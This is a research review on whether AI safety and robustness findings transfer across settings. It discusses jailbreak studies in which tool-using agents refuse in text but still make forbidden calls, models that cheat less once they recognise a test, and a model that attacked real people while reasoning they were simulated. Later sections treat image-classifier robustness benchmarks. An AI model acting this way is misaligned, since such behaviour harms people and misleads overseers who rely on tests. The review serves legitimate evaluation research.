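In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models in February 2026, using seven jailbreak scenarios in each of six fields, including finance, education and law. They varied the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. The neutral version had no safety advice. The safety-reinforced version added an instruction to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and the tool-encouraging version added an instruction to call the relevant tools before replying.

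A program with fixed rules listed the forbidden calls, $F(x)$, in each interaction $x$. The text counted as safe if the final reply contained a refusal and none of the personal data that the researchers had planted. The GAP measure counts interactions with safe text and at least one forbidden call:

$$\mathrm{GAP}(x)=\text{safe text}(x)\;\wedge\;F(x)\neq\varnothing$$

Under the safety-reinforced prompt, 219 of about 4,500 jailbreak interactions (roughly 5%) met this definition, and every model produced some. The model made one forbidden call in 167 of these cases and two in the other 52. Almost half of the 219 cases came from the legal scenarios.

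Some of these cases may be less serious than they look. The tool calls come before the final reply, so a model may have run a query and then withheld the result because it was confidential. Cartagena and Teixeira still count the query as a violation. They separately track a worse outcome, in which the model makes a forbidden call and personal data appear in its reply. This happened in 1% to 33% of interactions under the safety-reinforced prompt, depending on the model.

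The main safety measure is the share of interactions without any forbidden call. A low GAP rate does not mean a model is safe, because a model that never refuses has a rate of zero.

| Model | Neutral | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
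| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

The system prompt changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. GPT-5.2 drops from second under the safety-reinforced prompt to fifth under the tool-encouraging one, while DeepSeek rises from last to second.

Much of the variation comes from how often a model uses tools at all. Claude made no tool call in 74% of interactions under the neutral prompt. In interactions with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. When encouraged to use tools, DeepSeek made fewer calls, and its share of interactions without any call rose from 7% to 35%. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain this. A hospital that needs its agent to query databases would learn little from a safety score that was high because the model didn't query them.

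Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models generate text and tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mostly affected the text. But the processes can't be entirely separate, because the safety-reinforced prompt reduced forbidden calls in all six models.

### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked inside the models for the cause. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each request in three forms: as ordinary chat, with tools available, and with tools plus wording that put pressure on the model. They then took the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe call in a separate run with tools:

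$$\Delta=\frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

This measure, $\Delta$, can be much larger than the GAP rate for the same model. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests in chat. With tools, it makes unsafe calls on 30 of those 80 requests and on 10 of the other 20, and it ends five of these 40 interactions with a refusal. Then $\Delta$ is 30/80, or 37.5%, and the GAP rate is 5/100, or 5%.

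| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after all, with tools | Unsafe call after all, with tools and pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

The refusal rate in chat predicted the gap poorly. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often, but Qwen's gap was more than twice Llama's. Pressure had less effect than the move from chat to tools. Command R's small gap again reflects how rarely it used tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

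The prompts with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording changed along with the setting. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the gap to the tools alone.

To look for a cause, they recorded each model's internal values just before it began to respond. They subtracted the average for harmless chat requests from the average for harmful ones to get a direction. A new request's refusal signal is its position along that direction. In a toy model with two internal values, harmful requests might average (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the direction is (1, 0) and the signal is the first value. If a harmful request gives (3, 1) in chat and (2, 1) when tools are available, its signal has fallen from 3 to 2.

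The signal was significantly weaker with tools in four of the five models, all except Llama. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.86. Resetting the signal to its value in chat, which in the toy model means changing (2, 1) back to (3, 1), prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models. In Gemma it prevented 90%, but almost always because the model made no call at all. Of the calls the five models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

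The weakened signal therefore seems to explain only part of the gap, and it may not measure refusal in every model. Removing the direction should make a model refuse less often. It did in Command R, Mistral and Llama, but Qwen's refusal rate in chat rose from 78% to 94% and Gemma's from 66% to 100%. For those two models, the experiment may have restored a signal other than refusal.

Strengthening the signal further did not solve the problem either. In Mistral and Llama, a signal strong enough to stop nearly all unsafe calls also stopped 87% to 90% of calls on harmless requests.

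### From one agent to a team

Companies also split jobs among several agents. Operators would like to predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, much as researchers use small proxy models to predict large ones. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works with five Claude models. They gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine copies of the same model, with one as project manager and eight as programmers who couldn't message one another.

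In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which mattered more.

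Teams gave less weight to safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's detection rate for sepsis cases was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The drop was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only one point with Sonnet 4.6 and five with Opus 4.1.

The second task was to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, about half of which were misinformation. The safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, about three points, while the other four models lost 12 to 17. The sepsis results alone would suggest that more capable models make worse teams, but the news results suggest almost the opposite. The sizes of the drops are hard to compare, partly because there were only about 45 accurate articles for 50 places. Even a perfect program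 would have recommended around 10% misinformation, twice the limit in the stated goal.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. The difference fell to four points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm to patients and tried to fix it. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the drop only for Opus 4.7.

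The sepsis estimate may be somewhat too high. Another language model labelled the behaviours from the agents' transcripts, and it had already been given the number of cases each program missed. It had to support every label with a quotation, but those numbers could still have influenced its labels.

Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification. This brought most teams close to the single agent on both tasks, but it didn't fully work for the Opus 4.6 team on the news task, where the team still scored eight points lower.

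### Small test sets, automatic graders and settings

Researchers need to know that a result isn't noise before they ask whether it transfers. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found problems at every stage of the usual jailbreak test.

Common test sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some studies use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. If two models are tested on separate sets of that size, the difference between the attack's success rates is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so a ten-point gap could be due to chance. The interval also doesn't account for how real users' requests differ from the test prompts, which are mostly short, repetitive and in English.

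Running the same prompt many times provides less evidence than running as many different prompts. Each percentage in the GAP table above is based on about 756 interactions, but these come from only 84 different prompts, each run nine times. When Cartagena and Teixeira checked the effect of this repetition by using only one run of each configuration, 13 of the 16 differences between system prompts that had passed their strictest test still held.

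Minor settings can change an attack's measured success rate as much as a new defence does. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B and changed only technical details, such as the template that marks the user's turn and the model's numerical precision. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. Without a system prompt, it was 47%.

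The attack's goal can also make some models look more robust than they are. Many automated attacks search for an input that makes the model begin its reply with a fixed phrase of agreement, which is harder to get from a model that would normally word its agreement differently. One defence, trained against an attack of this type, also held up fairly well against others that aimed at the same phrase, but it remained vulnerable to an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request.

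Researchers usually use another model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular graders on more than five million replies. The graders' success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models, so the choice of grader can decide which of two models seems safer.

Grading errors also add up when an attacker tries repeatedly. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as harmful and its errors are independent, an attack that gets 100 safe replies has a 63% chance of at least one false success, compared with 1% for an attack that gets one safe reply. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence. The tool-call studies avoid part of this problem because they define forbidden calls with fixed rules.

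Beyer and colleagues also present the case for small test sets. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of computations per prompt, so larger sets would exclude researchers with little money. Fifty prompts are enough to show that an attack nearly always works, but too few to rank two defences that differ by a few points.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Even a large, well-graded test can mislead if its task is easier than the one people care about. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging film reviews to answering graduate-level science questions. They ran each question 24 ways, using paraphrases, stray characters and different sampling settings, and called a model consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

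Consistency rose with performance, which accounted for 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On film reviews, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time and consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. An earlier benchmark of questions about tables had shown the same pattern. On one of its easier datasets, most models scored 80% to 90% and had a robustness score of about 75%. On a harder dataset about company finances, they scored about 40% and had a robustness score of about 50%.

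A robustness result from an easy task may therefore be too optimistic for a hard one. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude instead that robustness may need less separate study, because they expect it to improve by itself as models master more tasks.

That seems too strong. They tested only harmless changes to prompts and settings and say that their conclusions may not extend to strong attacks or tool use. On the sepsis task, the most capable model had the largest drop between the single-agent and team setups. Models with similar performance can also differ in consistency. On one reading-comprehension dataset, the larger of two related models was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%, although their performance differed by only one point.

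Part of the correlation is also expected. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues point out that the models were far more consistent than they would be if errors fell at random across the 24 versions. But errors tend to fall on the same difficult questions. A model that gets the same 96 reviews right and the same four wrong every time has 96% accuracy and perfect consistency.

### A ranking that held with two models

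A ranking can hold when the language model changes. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve set-ups of six guardrails, which are separate checks that block harmful instructions, plans or actions. Each was tested on an agent controlling a simulated household robot under five jailbreak attacks, first with GPT-4o planning the robot's actions and then with DeepSeek-V3.2.

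The overall order of the twelve set-ups was identical with both models. It rests on the average of five measures:

- how many attacks got past the guardrail;
- how many led to harm in the simulator;
- how many safe instructions the guardrail blocked;
- how many safe tasks the robot completed;
- how much the guardrail slowed the robot down.

Eleven of the twelve set-ups kept the same order relative to one another when ranked by the share of attacks that got past the guardrail. The exception was MADRA, in which several language-model agents debate whether an instruction is safe. It fell from second place to fifth as its share of missed attacks rose from 22% to 48%. In the ranking by harm in the simulator, it fell from second to eighth.

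The guardrails' scores varied more between models than their ranking did. RoboSafe, the strictest guardrail, let through the fewest attacks with both models, but the share rose from 7% with GPT-4o to 23% with DeepSeek. An operator who cared only about preventing harm would rank it first. It came last overall because it also blocked 91% of safe instructions with GPT-4o and 75% with DeepSeek.

The design helps explain why so much carried over. Several set-ups check the user's instruction before the planning model does anything, so changing that model barely changes what they check. One attack used the same type of rewording for both models, and a version of Llama Guard missed 67.22% of attacks in each case. However, MADRA also checks instructions early, so early checking doesn't explain its fall. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks adapted to the planning model, but one of the two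 attacks they cite only adds a fictional context to the instruction.

### Models that recognise a test

The experiments so far rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. That assumption is weaker if the model can recognise a test, an ability that cheema (2026) calls evaluation awareness in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether four models could tell tests from real use. Their accuracy was close to chance when they sorted records of ordinary coding work. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 could tell real use from tests of whether they would sabotage safety research.

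According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The monitors are usually other models, which read an agent's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. If that text becomes less informative, researchers will also find it harder to tell whether a model suspected it was being tested.

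A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for robustness findings if it changes the model's behaviour. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As Cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

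*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a small experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt that identified the task as part of a benchmark reduced the rate of cheating from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The post describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. If the effect is general, a low rate of cheating in an obvious test would be poor evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

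Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real targets as simulated. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

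## Which results carry over and which do not

Image classifiers can't detect that they are being tested, but their scores still vary from one test to the next. The best argument for narrow experiments is that defences can keep the same ranking even when every score falls. A developer choosing between two defences mainly needs to know which is better, so one small benchmark might be enough, much as tests with one language model were nearly enough to rank the robot guardrails in section seven. The best-known evidence for this argument comes from measurements of ordinary accuracy, with no attacker involved.

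### Lower scores in the same order

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made the new ImageNet test set described in section one and rebuilt CIFAR-10's test set in the same way. A classifier's accuracy on the new images was close to a straight-line function of its accuracy on the old ones (both in percent):

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } a_{\text{new}}=1.69\,a_{\text{old}}-72.7\qquad\text{ImageNet: } a_{\text{new}}=1.11\,a_{\text{old}}-20.2$$

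Two ImageNet classifiers that score 70% and 80% on the old images should score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones. Both lose more than 11 points, but the better one's lead grows from 10 points to about 11. Rankings were less consistent among classifiers with similar scores. The network that ranked first on the old images ranked third on the new ones, and the one that ranked fourth moved up to first, although both scored 72.2% on the new images.

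Recht and colleagues considered three causes for the drop. Sampling error is far too small to explain a loss of 11 points. Years of tuning on the old test images could also have inflated the scores. If tuning had inflated later networks' scores more than earlier ones', the later networks should have improved less on the new images than on the old ones, but they improved more. Tuning could still have inflated every network's score by the same amount.

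The remaining cause was that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues knew what share of paid workers had picked each photograph as an example of its class. They built three correctly labeled test sets from the same pool of photographs. The sets differed in how often workers had picked their images.

| Average share of workers who picked an image | Average change in accuracy from the old test set |
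| --- | --- |
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of photographs alone changed accuracy by about 14 percentage points. That is roughly the gap between the most and least accurate convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet (an influential network from 2012) and a few designed to match it.

A simple model shows how scores can change this much without affecting the order. Suppose each classifier has a skill $s$, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Under the model's assumptions,

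$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. With $\sigma=1$ and $\mu=0$, classifiers with skills of 1 and 2 score 76% and 92%. If the average difficulty rises to 0.5, they score 64% and 86%. The order holds because an image that is harder for one classifier is harder for all of them. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and don't claim that it is the true explanation.

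One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also fell almost exactly on the line, so learning to resist small ℓ∞ changes gave it no extra protection on the new photographs.

### A dataset built to be different

The new test sets imitated the old ones, and the networks had learned from the original training images. Both factors could have helped preserve the order. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) removed them with a dataset that has the same number of classes as ImageNet and 1,000 images per class, but is otherwise very different. It shares no classes with ImageNet. A program chose the images from the web by their captions, and no person checked the labels. A network could identify which of the two datasets an image came from with 97% accuracy.

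Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known architectures from scratch on ImageNot. To avoid steering the result towards the known ranking, they gave every architecture the same tuning budget, fixed in advance. The nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

The architectures' accuracy relative to AlexNet carried over from ImageNet to ImageNot, but their leads in percentage points did not. Accuracy ranged from about 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot. When Salaudeen and Hardt divided each score by AlexNet's score on the same dataset, the ratios for the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99 and lay close to a line with a slope of 1.01. The best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, but its lead shrank from 28 percentage points on ImageNet to 20 on ImageNot.

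Some researchers argue that a benchmark should mainly provide reliable rankings, because the field uses benchmarks to decide which ideas to develop further. ImageNot has noisy labels, and models score much lower on it than on ImageNet, but it would have led researchers to favour the same architectures. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that rankings on ImageNet also largely agree across metrics, although comparisons more detailed than rank order can depend on the metric.

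The argument is convincing for Salaudeen and Hardt's purpose, which is progress in research, but it doesn't help a hospital that needs to know how many patients a system will misdiagnose. Their nine architectures covered a wide range of accuracy, although a few were nearly tied on ImageNet, so the overall order was easier to preserve than it would be for nine variants of one defence. Salaudeen and Hardt cite an earlier study in which rankings did not replicate cleanly on smaller, older datasets.

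They came closest to testing robustness when they applied 17 random alterations, such as blurring and cropping, to the test images. Relative improvements stayed similar on the two datasets, and the alterations made the top two networks swap places on both. But random alterations are much easier to withstand than ones chosen by an attacker.

### Robust accuracy under 29 changes

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether similar lines exist for accuracy under attack. It covered 706 networks, 187 already published and 519 trained for the study. Of these, 396 were trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 239 to resist ℓ2 changes of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and 56 to resist ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 on ImageNet. The other 15 were trained to resist corruptions or other attacks.

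The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts, in which the attack stays the same but the images change. Eight are new image collections, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, and 15 are corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. It also has six threat shifts, in which the images stay the same but the attack is one the network wasn't trained against. Two of these attacks use a larger budget or a different ℓp measure, one recolours the image, one moves its pixels slightly, and two limit the change using an estimate of how different the image looks to people.

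The table shows the average loss of robust accuracy, in percentage points.

| Networks | Dataset shifts | Threat shifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, trained against ℓ∞ | 27 | 22 |

Levels of robust accuracy did not carry over, but for many of the changes they were predictable. Li and colleagues fitted lines for the CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, with $x$ as robust accuracy on the original images under the known attack. R² is the share of the variation among networks that the line accounts for. The last column gives each line's prediction for a network with $x=70$.

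| Change | Fitted line | R² | Prediction at 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New image collections | 0.64x − 6.30 | 0.99 | 38.5% |
| Corruptions | 0.79x − 4.16 | 0.98 | 51.1% |
| Larger budget or different ℓp measure | 0.66x + 13.11 | 0.98 | 59.3% |
| The other four unseen attacks | 0.37x + 0.67 | 0.62 | 26.6% |

These lines come from the first version of the paper, from October 2023, but they agree with the latest version, which estimates that a network with perfect robust accuracy on the original images would reach only 66% under dataset shifts. Averaging the first two lines at $x=100$ gives the same figure. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, since the best network in the study scored about 71% on the original images.

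All four slopes are below 1. On new image collections, a ten-point lead in robust accuracy shrinks to 6.4 points, whereas a ten-point lead in ordinary accuracy grows to about 11 points on the remade ImageNet. For fog on ImageNet, the slope is about 0.1, so a ten-point lead shrinks to about one point.

### Reversals among the best networks

The prediction fails badly for some of the networks a developer is most likely to consider. The table compares three published CIFAR-10 networks. The predictions for unseen attacks combine the last two lines above, weighted by the number of attacks each covers.

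| Network's rank under the known attack | Known attack | Dataset shifts | Unseen attacks, predicted | Unseen attacks, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 70.8% | 44.5% | 38% | 35.8% |
| 2nd | 69.5% | 43.3% | 37% | 46.7% |
| 70th | 53.8% | 32.5% | 30% | 46.2% |

The 70th network trails the first by 17 points under the known attack but leads it by more than 10 under the unseen ones. The 70th was trained with hypersphere embedding, a method that makes the network compare the directions of its internal features and ignore their lengths. Under dataset shifts, the first network still leads by 12 points, so it remains the better choice for someone who expects unfamiliar images but a familiar attack.

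The measured scores are upper bounds on robustness, so weak attacks may have exaggerated the reversal. Li and colleagues found an average difference of 0.16 points between their main attack and AutoAttack, but they checked this only for the known type of change. Testing with stronger versions of the unseen attacks would show whether the 46.2% is real.

Such reversals can occur even when the correlation over many networks is high, because the correlation depends on how widely the networks vary. Suppose robust accuracy under unseen attacks rises by half a point for each point under the known attack, and individual networks scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 3 points. If robust accuracy under the known attack has a standard deviation of 10 points, the line accounts for a variance of 5² = 25 and the scatter for 3² = 9, so R² is 25/34, or 74%. Among the best networks, that standard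 deviation of 10 points might shrink to 2. The line then accounts for a variance of only 1, and R² falls to 10%, although the line and the scatter are unchanged.

The ten best networks in the published results scored between 64.7% and 70.8% under the known attack. Over that range, the lines predict differences of less than three points under unseen attacks, which the peculiarities of individual networks can easily outweigh. The tenth-best network scored 37.0% under unseen attacks, slightly more than the best one.

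The correlation also depends on which networks are included. When Li and colleagues removed weaker networks from the analysis, it fell considerably for several shifts, including noise, fog and contrast. Most of the weaker networks were ones they had trained themselves, using 20 architectures but only a few training methods. The published networks were trained in more varied ways, and this variety seems to weaken the correlation more than variety in architecture does. A line fitted mainly to networks trained with similar methods therefore predicts poorly for a network trained with a new one. For the CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2, removing weaker networks instead strengthened the correlation for most unseen attacks, because the two groups followed different lines.

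### Does the choice of benchmark create the line?

Findings about ordinary accuracy can also fail to transfer. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reported strong correlations between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy on a shifted one. These correlations appeared on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task. The results seemed to show that networks rarely gain accuracy from spurious correlations, which are patterns that improve predictions on the original data but worsen them elsewhere.

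*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney et al., 2022) reports exceptions in which networks with higher accuracy on the original distribution did worse on the shifted one. These cases appeared on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and on four of five other datasets. Choosing the network with the best original score, as many benchmarks recommend, can then mean choosing a worse one for the new setting. In other comparisons, the two accuracies show no clear relationship, or the shift is so severe that every network does poorly on the new data regardless of its original accuracy.

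The results may conflict because most benchmarks don't include the shifts that would cause a reversal. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a network that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. Suppose one classifier uses only an animal's shape and is right 90% of the time in every setting. Another uses only the background, so its accuracy equals the share of animals photographed in their usual surroundings.

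| Test set | Animals in usual surroundings | Shape classifier | Background classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Mild shift | 92% | 90% | 92% |
| Strong shift | 30% | 90% | 30% |

On a benchmark with only the mild shift, the background classifier would rank first and its shortcut would seem harmless. In this example, the problem can show up only when the share falls below 90%.

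In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive general conditions under which a shift can reveal that a network relies on spurious correlations. Under these conditions, the strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy should disappear. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show it, so they conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing methods that remove spurious correlations. For future datasets, they recommend in the 2026 conference version looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the data in ways a benchmark designer might not anticipate.

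A benchmark's average can also hide a subset of examples on which models that are more accurate overall do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 networks to detect abnormal chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from a source not used in training. They used one group of networks to search for a large subset of this kind, then tested other networks on it.

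Over all the images, the correlation between accuracy on the original and the new data was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, it was −0.60. To see how both can be true, suppose that 77 of 100 images are in the subset, and that network A gets 60 of them right and network B gets 57. If A gets 8 of the other 23 right and B gets 18, then B is more accurate overall, by 75 to 68, even though A is more accurate on the subset.

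The images that networks most often got wrong showed almost no correlation in either direction, so the subset wasn't just a collection of hard or mislabelled images. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. But the results varied widely between benchmarks. On PACS, which tests whether networks trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons can recognise sketches, the largest subset with a clear reversal had only 250 of 3,929 images.

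The method searches for reversals, so finding one doesn't show how likely a hospital is to have a similar mix of patients. One group of lung-lining conditions was somewhat more common in the X-ray subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). With such a small difference, a hospital would struggle to tell in advance whether its own patients resembled the subset.

The choice of benchmark therefore explains some of the lines, but probably not all of them. Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce the original test sets, without selecting for a particular pattern, and still found a line. ImageNot is also consistent with the newer results, because its architectures learned from the new data and could pick up whatever patterns were useful there. A network that is moved to new data without retraining keeps the patterns it learned before, even if they now lead to errors. There is thus better evidence that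 the ranking of architectures carries over after retraining than that the ranking of finished networks carries over to a new setting.

### From rankings to effects and explanations

Levels have carried over least reliably of the four kinds of claim from section one, although a fitted line can sometimes predict them. For the top network in OODRobustBench, the lines predicted 45.4% under dataset shifts, and the measured value was 44.5%. Rankings are more stable, particularly when the scores are far apart and the attack type stays the same.

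The effect of a defence is harder to predict from these lines, because a new method may move a network off the line. The table gives percentage-point differences in robust accuracy between pairs of networks in OODRobustBench. The last row is for ImageNet and the others are for CIFAR-10.

| Change | Known attack, original images | Dataset shifts | Unseen attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra synthetic training images | +9.0 | +6.9 | +4.3 |
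| Hypersphere embedding | +0.3 | +0.4 | +18.3 |
| Variation regularisation, a defence against unforeseen attacks | −2.5 | +0.3 | +8.2 |
| Cutout, which hides part of each training image | +0.9 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| A larger network (ResNet-152 instead of ResNet-50) | +11.6 | +4.9 | +3.5 |

Extra data and the larger network helped in every column, but by less under the new conditions. Someone relying on a standard test would have missed almost all the benefit of hypersphere embedding and would have rejected variation regularisation. The small differences for Cutout could easily be noise. Most of the networks came from published work, so some pairs may differ in more than the listed change. This makes the exact effect of each change less certain than the measured difference between the paired networks.

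Explanations have had fewer direct tests. One explanation, that scores depend on how people select a benchmark's images, has done fairly well. The three test sets that Recht and colleagues built support it, and so does LAIONet, a recreation of ImageNet from web images. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt) reports that ImageNet networks do much worse on LAIONet than on ImageNet, and traces the difference to the selection process. Choosing images by looking at them, as ImageNet's makers did, favours stereotypical examples, while choosing them by caption alone reduces this bias.

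Other explanations fail when researchers check more cases. One network in OODRobustBench lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, and its overall rank fell from 22nd to 57th. Its training method alone doesn't explain the drop, because three other networks trained with the same method had no such problem. However, Li and colleagues found large drops in every network trained with either AutoAugment or IDBH, two data-augmentation schemes that create extra training images by altering existing ones. They suggest that an image operation found only in these two schemes may be responsible. Researchers could test this by training networks with and without that operation.

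## Estimating how far a result generalises

Section eight used existing results from many conditions, but a developer more often has a gain measured on one or a few datasets and wants to know how much it could differ on the next one. Statistical methods can estimate this if someone first decides which parts of the experiment are supposed to vary.

### Splitting a measured gain into three parts

Suppose researchers test a defence on $D$ datasets, each with $n$ test images. They can write the gain in robust accuracy that they measure on dataset $j$ as

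$$y_j=\beta+u_j+e_j$$

Here $\beta$ is the common effect, the average gain over all the datasets the researchers want to draw conclusions about. The deviation $u_j$ is the true gain on dataset $j$ minus that average. The sampling error $e_j$ arises because the researchers test only $n$ images of each kind. The dataset is a random factor in this model, meaning the tested datasets represent a wider population of datasets.

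Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true gains across datasets, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the gain across single images. The gain on one image is +100 points if only the defended classifier classifies it correctly, −100 if only the undefended one does, and 0 otherwise. If the gain is +100 on 18% of images and −100 on 8%, the average gain is 10 points and $\sigma$ is 50 points.

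The average of the $D$ measured gains is $\beta$ plus the average deviation plus the average sampling error. Averaging $D$ independent deviations divides their variance by $D$, which gives $\tau^2/D$. The sampling error on one dataset has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and averaging over datasets divides this by $D$ as well. If the deviations and the sampling errors are independent of each other, the variances add:

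$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\tau^2}{D}+\frac{\sigma^2}{Dn}$$

The table uses $\tau=6$ points, $\sigma=50$ points and 10,000 images in all. The standard error is the square root of the total variance.

| Datasets | Images in each | Variance from datasets | Variance from images | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 36 | 0.25 | 6.0 points |
| 2 | 5,000 | 18 | 0.25 | 4.3 points |
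| 5 | 2,000 | 7.2 | 0.25 | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.6 | 0.25 | 2.0 points |

Spreading the same number of images over ten datasets cuts the standard error by two thirds, while testing a million images from one dataset would leave it at 6.0 points. The 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way with one dataset and about four with ten. A ten-point gain on a single dataset is therefore compatible with an average gain of zero.

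A hospital cares about its own images more than about the average over all datasets. The gain on one new dataset includes that dataset's own deviation from the average, so the variance of the prediction is larger by $\tau^2$. With ten tested datasets, the standard error of the prediction is $\sqrt{36+3.85}$, or 6.3 points, and testing more datasets cannot bring it below 6.

These calculations take $\tau$ as known, but nobody can estimate it from one dataset. A measured gain of 10 points could be an average gain of 10 with no deviation, 4 with a deviation of +6, or 16 with a deviation of −6. The error bar calculated from the test images alone is 0.5 points here. That is right for a claim about this dataset, but using it for a claim about datasets in general assumes that $\tau$ is zero.

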